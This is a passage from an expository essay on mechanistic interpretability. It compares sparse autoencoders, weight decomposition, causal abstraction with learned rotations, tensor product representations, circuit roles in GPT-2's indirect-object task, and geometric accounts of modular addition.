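$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2$$

Here $I_i$ is the importance of feature *i*. The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps. ReLU changes that because a negative overlap causes no error while only one feature is active.

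A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore represent far more features than it has neurons, with little interference between any two. Its neurons would be polysemantic, as in the pentagon, where a neuron that lies along A's direction also responds to B and E.

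Real networks have polysemantic neurons, but that doesn't prove superposition. Cammarata explains many of them by meanings that grew out of one another during training. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives another explanation, using an example with one on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of text, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one kind, three words remain equally likely whenever it is off, and the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, two words remain equally likely whether it is on or off, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their small networks resemble real ones.

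### Turning a state into a short list

If a state is the sum of a few directions from a large set, researchers should be able to work out the set from many examples. Sparse autoencoders are the most common tool for this. Bricken and colleagues used them on a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

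An SAE processes a list of activations **x** in two steps. The encoder computes a number $f_i$ for each entry *i* in its dictionary of directions, and the decoder multiplies each direction $d_i$ by its number and adds up the results:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - b_d) + b_e)_i, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

$W_e$ contains the encoder's weights, and $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants. Researchers call the entries latents. Because of the ReLU, most latents are at exactly zero for any one input, so the nonzero ones form a short list that describes the state. Training adjusts all the weights and directions to reduce

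$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the squared distance measures the reconstruction error and λ sets the price of using latents.

The pentagon example shows why the penalty matters. When only B is active, the state is (0.31, 0.95). A dictionary with just the two axes describes this state perfectly, but its latents add up to 1.26. A dictionary that contains B's direction describes it equally well with a single latent at 1. The reconstruction error is the same for both dictionaries, but the penalty is lower for the one with B's direction.

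Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion lists of activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions, and studied the one with 4,096 in detail. They wanted people to understand both when a latent is active and how it affects later computation. Since training uses only the activations, a latent's effect on the output is a separate check on its label. If a latent seems to stand for Korean text, raising it should make Korean words more likely.

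### Some features or the whole computation

The *weak* linear hypothesis, which few researchers dispute, is that networks represent some features as directions. Elhage and colleagues cite the finding that subtracting a language model's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The refusal direction is another example. The *strong* linear hypothesis is that the whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that anything else in the activations is noise. If so, a full catalogue of the directions and their effects on one another would explain the network.

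More examples of the weak hypothesis can't establish the strong one. An SAE describes any state as a sum of directions, whether or not the network uses the state that way, so a researcher who relies on SAEs will keep finding directions. Elhage and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect directions, which is that most of a network's arithmetic consists of weighted sums. A neuron can pick out a direction in the previous layer in one step, while a non-linear code would take several layers to read. This makes directions a convenient format but not necessarily the only one, and the circle of weekdays needs two directions together.

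The strong hypothesis is easier to test if it also implies that there is one correct catalogue. Larger dictionaries should then eventually stop yielding new entries, and repeated training runs should produce the same entries.

### Different dictionaries for the same network

Neither prediction has fit the evidence well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Earlier work had found *feature splitting*, in which a broad latent in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a latent for Base64 text became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

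Splitting alone would be fairly harmless, since a larger dictionary could just be a more detailed version of a smaller one. To test whether splitting was all that happened, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made it worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained similar information and the new latent duplicated it. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768. Reconstruction error was still falling at the largest size, so there was no obvious size at which a dictionary would be complete.

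A larger dictionary can also be further from the network's own parts. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with six latents describes a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single latent. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, so it favours the larger dictionary even though "blue square" is not one of the network's basic features.

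Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so such breakdowns miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents from one another.

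Even at a fixed size, repeated training runs can produce different results. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the lists of active latents may differ even when the dictionaries are fairly stable. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained three SAEs on each of several networks that solve physical equations, then matched their directions as closely as possible. The average cosine similarity was about 0.35, where 1 would mean identical directions.

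*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a condition under which the list of active latents is unique. The condition depends on the dictionary's *spark*, the size of the smallest set of its directions in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, a state made of at most *m* directions has only one such description. In the pentagon any three directions are dependent, so the spark is 3 and uniqueness holds only for *m* = 1, which is why "A and C" could pass for "B". The paper also cites a proof that one type of SAE finds unique features if it reconstructs every state perfectly with a fixed number of latents. Real SAEs always leave some error, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them directly.

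A defender can reply that what matters may stay the same when the dictionary changes. *PhysSAE* reports that a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable, and attributes this to the network rather than to any particular SAE. This is encouraging, but the measure was stable across retrained networks, while the directions varied across retrained SAEs, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whichever dictionary size suits the task. That is good advice for detecting Korean text, where it hardly matters whether another dictionary would divide Korean differently. But it matters a great deal for identifying the network's parts, because whether a feature is active then depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

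### The scores of networks that have learned nothing

Many SAE results rely on automatic labels and scores like those for GPT-2 XL's neurons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) tested these scores on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also replaced the models' weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and trained SAEs on the randomized models.

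In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. (In the smallest they did not, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.) The scores did fall to almost chance level in a control that gave each word a new random encoding every time it appeared. So the method can detect the absence of structure, but some structure evidently comes from the text. Most words and topics are rare, and a random network can preserve that. If the input is a sum of sparse features, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

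$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the list *z* of active features is the same, and researchers can still use an SAE to look for it. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation and also consider that random networks may make their inputs sparser.

The latents did differ in ways the scores did not measure. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected of more abstract features. In random models, they remained tied to one word or a few. A latent that fires only on "river" is easy to describe, so it scores well in both trained and random models. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they recommend random networks as a routine baseline. As with the random directions of 2013, being easy to describe turned out to be a poor test of whether something is part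 of the network's computation.

### Splitting the weights

An SAE describes the states a network passes through, but the weights and non-linear functions do the computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore decompose the weights instead. Several of them work at Goodfire, which also published Cammarata's essay.

Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

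$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{T}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction from its input, $V_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $U_c$. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition. The subcomponents and a remainder, Δ, sum exactly to the original matrix. Each piece is part of the original weights, so removing some leaves a network with the same architecture.

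On any one input, most subcomponents should be unnecessary. A second network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* *g* at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). To test these estimates, the experimenters multiply each subcomponent by a number *m* between its *g* and 1. This leaves a subcomponent with an importance of 1 unchanged, but one with an importance of 0 can be removed, kept or scaled down. The output should hardly change, whichever values of *m* they choose.

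Requiring this for *every* combination is much stricter than requiring it only when all the unimportant pieces are removed at once. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions by the same amount. Removing both changes nothing, but removing either one does, so the method has to count both as important. The rule also discourages feature splitting. If a general mechanism were divided into hundreds of specialised copies, one for each kind of input, switching the supposedly unused copies back on would make the output too large and push it in the wrong direction.

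There are too many combinations to try, so training samples them. Its objective has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The random term measures how far the output changes under randomly chosen partial removals. The adversarial term measures the same change under removals optimised to cause as much damage as possible. The importance term keeps the number of needed pieces low, the frequency term discourages pieces that are needed on many different inputs, and the last term keeps the remainder small. The β values set the balance between these terms.

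Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It used about 10,000 subcomponents in total, and an average token needed 205 of them. The method used almost the same total when it was given anywhere from half to four times its standard number of subcomponents, whereas transcoders, which are SAE-like substitutes for MLP blocks, used nearly all the latents they were given. This stable count is the best answer so far to feature splitting, though it doesn't by itself show that every run finds the same subcomponents.

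The results for attention are perhaps the most relevant to locality. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the model's attention to the previous token to one subcomponent of the query weights, which determine what a position looks for, and one of the key weights, which determine what it offers. Both were spread over several heads, although researchers often credit this behaviour to a single head and this model has one that fits the description. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query subcomponents had little effect. The behaviour can therefore be described with two subcomponents, but describing it by heads would take several. Both subcomponents are needed because the attention score multiplies what one reads by what the other reads.

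The short descriptions are still quite rough. The original model has a loss of 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents of nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Some subcomponents also did two unrelated jobs, one when their input was positive and another when it was negative, much as a neuron can. As a practical test, the experimenters rewrote one subcomponent by hand to change how the model completes emoticons. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples caused fewer side effects, and the experimenters had picked a favourable case for the edit.

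A more worrying result for local explanations is that the divergence between the original and altered predictions rose from 0.83 to 40 when the optimiser had 320 steps, rather than 20, to search for damaging removals. Removing pieces the method had marked as unimportant could therefore severely distort the output when those removals were combined. Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine explanations of single inputs into larger ones, but they don't know how much robustness that requires. They also haven't yet worked out how the subcomponents interact inside the MLP neurons, where the non-linear computation takes place. Their diagrams show which pieces influence which, but a diagram alone isn't enough to calculate the model's answer.

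## The view that explanations need variables spread over many units

A list of directions or pieces of weights describes a network's parts, but not necessarily the calculation they carry out. Some researchers therefore start by writing down a simple algorithm that could solve the task, then look for its variables inside the network. On this view, the variables explain the behaviour, and many neurons may jointly represent one variable while also helping to represent others.

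*Causal Abstraction* compares this approach to cognitive science, where David Marr described an algorithmic level of analysis between the biochemistry of the brain and observable behaviour. Someone can write an algorithm for almost any simple task, but it is harder to show that the network uses that algorithm and doesn't reach the same answers in some other way.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

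Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The algorithm is the high-level model, and the network is the low-level model, with its activations as variables. For each variable *X* of the algorithm, an alignment map specifies which aspect *Y* of the network's state holds *X* and gives a function τ that translates the network's values into the algorithm's.

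In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use two-digit addition to illustrate how to test such a map. The algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. In the base input, 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source input, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. An interchange intervention on the algorithm sets the carry in the base problem to its value in the source problem, so the algorithm adds 17 and 25 without carrying and gets 32. If some aspect of the network's state holds the carry, copying that aspect from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 32 too. This is a demanding test because 32 isn't the right answer to either problem.

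The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if

$$\tau(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input *x* and every intervention that sets some low-level variables *I* to values *i*. Here *L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. On the left, the experimenter intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the algorithm. The two routes must always lead to the same place.

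Trained networks rarely meet this standard, so researchers usually report how often the two outputs agree. This is the interchange-intervention accuracy:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(x,s) \in P} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\tau(L_{Y \leftarrow Y(s)}(x)) = H_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(\tau(x))\,\right]$$

*P* is a set of pairs, each with a base input *x* and a source input *s*. *Y*(*s*) and *X*(*s*) are the values of *Y* and *X* on the source. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

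### A variable that no neuron holds

Earlier work on causal abstraction aligned each variable with its own separate group of neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how this can fail. Suppose a network receives two binary digits, *a* and *b*, and outputs the number they form, 2*a* + *b*. In between, it stores them as

$$h_1 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which is a rotation by 45 degrees. Later computation can recover them with *a* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and *b* = (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2.

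Let the base input be *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and the source input be *a* = 0, *b* = 1. If the algorithm takes only *a* from the source, both digits are 0, so the output should be 0. The table shows what the network does when an experimenter swaps different aspects of its state. The last column gives the interchange-intervention accuracy for *a* over all 16 pairs of base and source inputs.

| Swapped | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *a* | *b* | Output | Accuracy, all pairs |
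|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Neuron *h*₁ | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Neuron *h*₂ | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 25% |
| Both neurons | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The *a*-axis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Swapping *h*₁ changes both variables, and swapping *h*₂ changes neither, because *h*₂ has the same value on both inputs. To swap along the *a*-axis, the experimenter calculates *a* and *b* from the neurons, replaces *a*, and converts the result back into neuron values. This changes both neurons but only one variable, *a*. Neither neuron holds *a* by itself. If *h*₁ is 0, the digits are equal, but they could both be 0 or both be 1. Yet *a* is a real variable of this network, since an experimenter can change it separately and the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts.

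In the first row, doing nothing scores 50%, because half of the sources have the same *a* as the base. An accuracy therefore means little without a baseline, and the result depends on which pairs the experimenter includes. Mueller and colleagues note that naive sampling of inputs can leave out crucial cases.

In the rotated coordinates, *a* is perfectly local. So this position doesn't require every variable to belong to the network's overall state, and it partly overlaps with the view that the right parts are directions. The two views differ mainly in how researchers choose the axes. A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without regard to any particular task. In the view described here, a direction or subspace counts as a variable because changing it has the effect that an algorithm predicts.

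### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced, learns it. The experimenter chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates that each variable may occupy. For one variable, the intervention replaces the layer's activations with

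$$h' = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R\,h(x) + P_1 R\,h(s)\right)$$

where *h*(*x*) and *h*(*s*) are the activations on the base and the source and *R* is a rotation. After rotation, $P_1$ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and $P_0$ keeps the others. The search starts from a random rotation, compares the network's output after each swap with the algorithm's, and adjusts *R* by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's own weights stay fixed.

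One experiment used a task called hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects and must output "true" if the first two have the same relation to each other as the last two, and "false" otherwise. The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and for A, B, C, D, where neither does, but "false" for A, B, C, C, where only the second pair matches. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for each pair, that record whether the objects in the pair match. The network had three layers, with 16 neurons each in the version described here, and it solved the task perfectly, even for objects absent from its training data.

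In the first layer, the best learned rotation had an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1.00. When the experimenters replaced it with the closest alignment to individual neurons, accuracy fell to 0.73. A separate search over groups of neurons reached only 0.60, but it covered only groups in sliding windows, so it missed the better 0.73 alignment. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out every group of neurons, but it is good evidence that the two variables don't line up with the neurons. In the third layer, even the rotation reached only 0.50, about chance, perhaps because the network had already combined the two variables into an answer.

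The experimenters also tried an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was the identity of the first object. This algorithm also solves the task, but accuracy in the first layer was only about 0.52, so the search evidently can't find just any variable in this network. They then used a second rotation to look for the first object's identity inside the variable for whether the first pair matches. This also failed, which suggests that the network stored the relation itself.

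The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model tested on whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and some contained a negation. A rotation of layer 9 found variables for the negation and for the relation between the two words, again with an accuracy of 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the closest neuron alignment. But the variable for the relation could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. Layer 9 stored the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation, rather than the relation itself. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the researcher has described the variable correctly.

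Results for larger language models are less clear. The table shows Mueller and colleagues' results for two variables in Llama 3.1 8B: the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question and the carry in addition. Each figure is the interchange-intervention accuracy in the best layer.

| Method | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation | 91% | 65% |
| Selected single coordinates | 73% | 58% |
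| Selected SAE features | 65% | 55% |
| Whole state at one token | 68% | 45% |

Rotation did best on both, and SAE features did no better than single coordinates. However, the coordinates were from the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so the comparison is weak evidence about the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues used. On the carry in another model, Gemma 2 2B, rotation reached 35%, while selected coordinates reached 43%. A set of coordinates is a special case of a subspace, so the search for a rotation can evidently miss good alignments.

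An accuracy of 65% for the carry is hard to interpret. The model may use a different algorithm for addition, or it may use this one and hold the carry in a form that a rotation can't isolate. In the second case, a more flexible map could help. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that non-linear maps scored higher than rotation on several variables, but they warn that such maps are expressive enough to find variables that the model doesn't have. The original search had a milder form of this problem, since it could raise the accuracy in networks with random weights, but only when the layers were far wider than the input.

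### Storing which word goes where

So far each variable has held a single fact, but many tasks also depend on how several things are arranged. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding up one vector for each word, "dogs chase cats" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, because the network has to bind each word to its place in the sentence.

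Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, *tensor product representations*, in a 1990 paper. It divides a structure into fillers, which are its elements, and roles, which are the positions they occupy. In the example, "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. If each filler has a vector $f_i$ and each role a vector $r_i$, the whole structure is

$$E = W\left(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\right) + b$$

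The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, producing a grid of numbers. *W* and *b* then stretch, rotate and shift the sum of the grids to fit the network's activations.

A small example, which leaves out the verb as well as *W* and *b*, shows how the sum keeps track of order. Let "cats" be (2, 1) and "dogs" be (1, 3), and let subject be (0.6, 0.8) and object be (−0.8, 0.6). The two sentences then become

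$$\text{cats chase dogs} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 2.2 \\ -1.8 & 2.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dogs chase cats} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying each row by the subject vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the subject of the first sentence. The first row gives 0.4 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 2 and the second gives −1.8 × 0.6 + 2.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the result is (2, 1), the vector for "cats". All four numbers in the grid depend on both nouns, so none of them stands for a noun or a position, but the grid as a whole is still a sum of separate parts, one for each noun in its position.

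Smolensky proposed this as a way to design networks. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* tests whether ordinary networks learn it without being designed to. In its method, DISCOVER, a researcher chooses a set of roles and fits the vectors, *W* and *b* so that the equation matches the network's activations as closely as possible. The researcher then replaces the activations with the equation's output and checks whether the network still gives the right answer.

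The simplest tests used small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Across these three tasks and four designs, the equation preserved at least 97% accuracy on average when each role gave a letter's position from both ends of the list. A scheme in which all letters shared one role did badly, as expected if the networks store order. A scheme based on each letter's neighbours also did worse, although it had 729 roles instead of 21, so the good results don't come simply from having more numbers to fit.

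The largest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. The experimenters replaced the activations in every layer for the varying part of the input. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's.

They also edited single facts, which is closer to an interchange intervention. To move "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" in its old role and added the vector for "polite" in its new one. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Accuracy averaged 0.903 across 31 kinds of edit. When they edited only the activations at the changed word, replacing a word worked almost as well,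 but moving a word to a new role worked much less well. In this model, information about structure seems to be more spread out across the sentence than information about which words are in it.

On a directions view, a network might just have one direction for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object", with no separate variables for word and role. To test this, the experimenters left some combinations out when fitting the equation and checked whether it could predict them. If the network stored each combination separately, the best strategy would be to guess the order of the *n* missing combinations, which succeeds once in *n*! attempts. The equation did clearly better than guessing in nearly all cases, though not for arithmetic in GPT-OSS. This result is the paper's best evidence that the networks combine words and roles systematically.

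However, the researchers supplied the roles, and the inputs followed fixed templates. A good fit also doesn't show that the network distinguishes every role, because a scheme with unnecessary distinctions can fit equally well. The researchers also trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from a language model's activations at the final full stop. Oddly, it reconstructed 71% of sentences correctly from the activations in GPT-OSS's middle layer, but 96% from the equation's version of those activations. The researchers conclude that the network only approximates the symbolic structure and that the equation removes the noise. This is plausible, but it also means that the equation is an idealisation rather than an exact account of the activations.

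### Roles within a circuit

An explanation can also describe components by the roles they play in a circuit. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for this task is to list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model rated the right name as more likely than the other 99.3% of the time.

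To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a method called path patching. It replaces what one head sends directly to a chosen later component with what it would have sent for a similar sentence with three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" falls, that connection matters. The resulting circuit contains 26 heads in seven classes, and three classes correspond roughly to the steps of the algorithm:

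- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first one and record its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Such descriptions depend on one another. An S-inhibition head makes the name mover heads attend less to "John", which it couldn't do in a network without name mover heads. The same component may also have different roles in different circuits. Induction heads are known for continuing repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they make B more likely after the next A. In this circuit, they help to signal where the first "John" was, so a researcher who knew only their usual role would get their role here wrong.

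The account also implies that repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors, since the model would be relying on detecting the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

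Mueller and colleagues tested two of the circuit's variables for alignment, the position and the identity of the repeated name, using the outputs of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. A learned rotation worked noticeably better than selected coordinates for the identity, with an error of 2.08 instead of 2.35, but hardly better for the position, with 2.20 instead of 2.22. How much a rotation helps can therefore vary even between two variables of one algorithm.

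*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test bed, partly because the model gets about a fifth of the prompts in its sample wrong. But the original explanation was incomplete even for prompts the model gets right. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. They did not explain the MLP blocks, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP block after the first.

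They also removed all the name mover heads, and the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, then did the copying. Describing the circuit by roles works better here than listing its heads, since the role of name mover still exists when different heads fill it. The result also shows why a circuit that reproduces the behaviour may not be the only one that does.

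For a stricter test, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit were complete, the two should still have performed similarly. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class. But when the researchers searched for the combinations that produced the largest gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original preference of 3.56. These combinations usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation, so the seven roles do not capture everything the model uses to pick the name.

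## The view that explanations lie in the geometry of whole populations

On the geometric view, an explanation of a network should refer to the shapes its activations form across many inputs and to the paths the state takes through them. For example, a language model's activations for the seven days of the week form a ring in calendar order. Other shapes may be curves, triangles of probabilities or attractors, which are states that neighbouring states move towards. A researcher can find the ring only by comparing activations for different days. A variable such as the carry in addition, by contrast, has a value on every input, and a researcher can look for the part of the state that holds it.

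The idea comes from neuroscientists who study the joint activity of many nerve cells. In a population code, each cell responds most strongly to certain values of a quantity, and the cells together cover its whole range.

A whole population's activations can form a shape that occupies only part of the activation space. The weekday ring lies roughly in a plane, so a researcher who accepts subspaces as parts can call it local. But knowing which plane matters isn't enough to know whether the points in it form a ring, a square or a random scatter.

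### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition is the best-understood example. It works like a clock, where nine hours after five o'clock is two o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out most of its algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) summarises and extends their work.

The network stores each number as a position on several circles. For a number *a* and a modulus *p*, it holds cos(*ka*) and sin(*ka*), where *k* is 2π/*p* times a whole number called a key frequency. At frequency 1 the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 go round the circle once, and at frequency 12 they go round twelve times. The network then multiplies and combines these values so that

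$$\cos(ka)\cos(kb) - \sin(ka)\sin(kb) = \cos(k(a+b))$$

and does the same for the sine. Adding numbers has become adding angles, and no separate step is needed for totals above *p*, since a full turn leads back to the start. Finally, every candidate answer *c* gets the score cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), summed over the key frequencies. The right answer scores 1 on each circle.

A single circle would not separate the candidate answers well. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 12, an answer that is off by one scores 0.29, but an answer that is off by five scores 0.99, because five steps of 12 make 60, just over a full turn of 59. At other frequencies, different wrong answers score highly, so only the right answer scores highly at all of them.

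This account refers to angles, which many neurons represent jointly. But Nanda and colleagues could describe only the MLP block's inputs and outputs, not how its neurons turned one into the other.

### A layer that computes an integral

Yip and colleagues opened the box in a slightly different network, whose attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. It averages their positions on each circle, which gives a point at the halfway angle, *k*(*a* + *b*)/2. The MLP block then has to double this angle. (Researchers call this the "pizza" algorithm, and Nanda's the "clock".)

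The main network had a modulus of 59 and 512 MLP neurons, most of which worked almost entirely at one of four key frequencies. Each neuron also has a phase φ, which determines the halfway angles it responds to. Its effect on the candidate answers has a phase of almost exactly 2φ. If infinitely many such neurons had phases spread evenly round the circle, their contributions would add up to an integral:

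$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The right-hand side is the clock score, up to a constant. A real layer has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. Each rectangle's height is the expression inside the integral at that neuron's phase, and its width depends on the neuron's weights.

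A clock with twelve hours, one frequency and eight neurons shows how the sum works. Let the phases be 45° apart and the input be 5 + 9, so that the halfway angle is 210°. Four neurons are then active (the table leaves out a factor that is the same for all eight):

| Phase | Activation | Answer it favours most |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.50 | 6 |
| 135° | 0.97 | 3 |
| 180° | 0.87 | 0 |
| 225° | 0.26 | 9 |

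None of the four neurons favours 2, the right answer. But if each neuron is drawn as an arrow on the clock face, with a length equal to its activation, the arrows add up to one that points to 62.6°, close to 2, which is at 60°. The total score is 0.80 for 2, 0.71 for 3 and 0.67 for 1.

Someone who labelled these neurons separately could get every label right and still not know why the network answers 2. The labels would also record each neuron's exact phase, which hardly matters. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a similar network, that with random phases the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) extends this kind of result to idealised networks with square waves in place of cosines. In Yip and colleagues' main network, the gaps between neighbouring phases at one frequency averaged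 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about as irregular as random placement would make them. Drawing a new set of phases would therefore change every neuron's label but leave the layer's calculation almost the same.

At the four key frequencies, the actual sum differed from the integral by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also used the weights alone, without trying every input, to prove limits on this error, but these limits were much looser, at 48–70%. They then trained 151 networks from different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency, and in those networks the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

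Even so, the integral at each neuron's main frequency is incomplete. When *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other on a circle, their average is close to the centre, so its angle is hard to determine. The neurons compensate with a weaker response at twice their main frequency.

A defender of single-neuron explanations can fairly point out that the layer's output is still a sum with one term per neuron. Each neuron's contribution has a meaning on its own, unlike those of the two units in "they differ". The geometric account adds the rule that makes the sum useful, which concerns how the phases are spread over the whole group.

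One shape may not explain a whole task, though. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a small transformer on multiplication modulo 165, where multiplying by some numbers can't be undone. The network sorted the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with 165, and each of the larger classes had its own set of frequencies.

### Curves in language models

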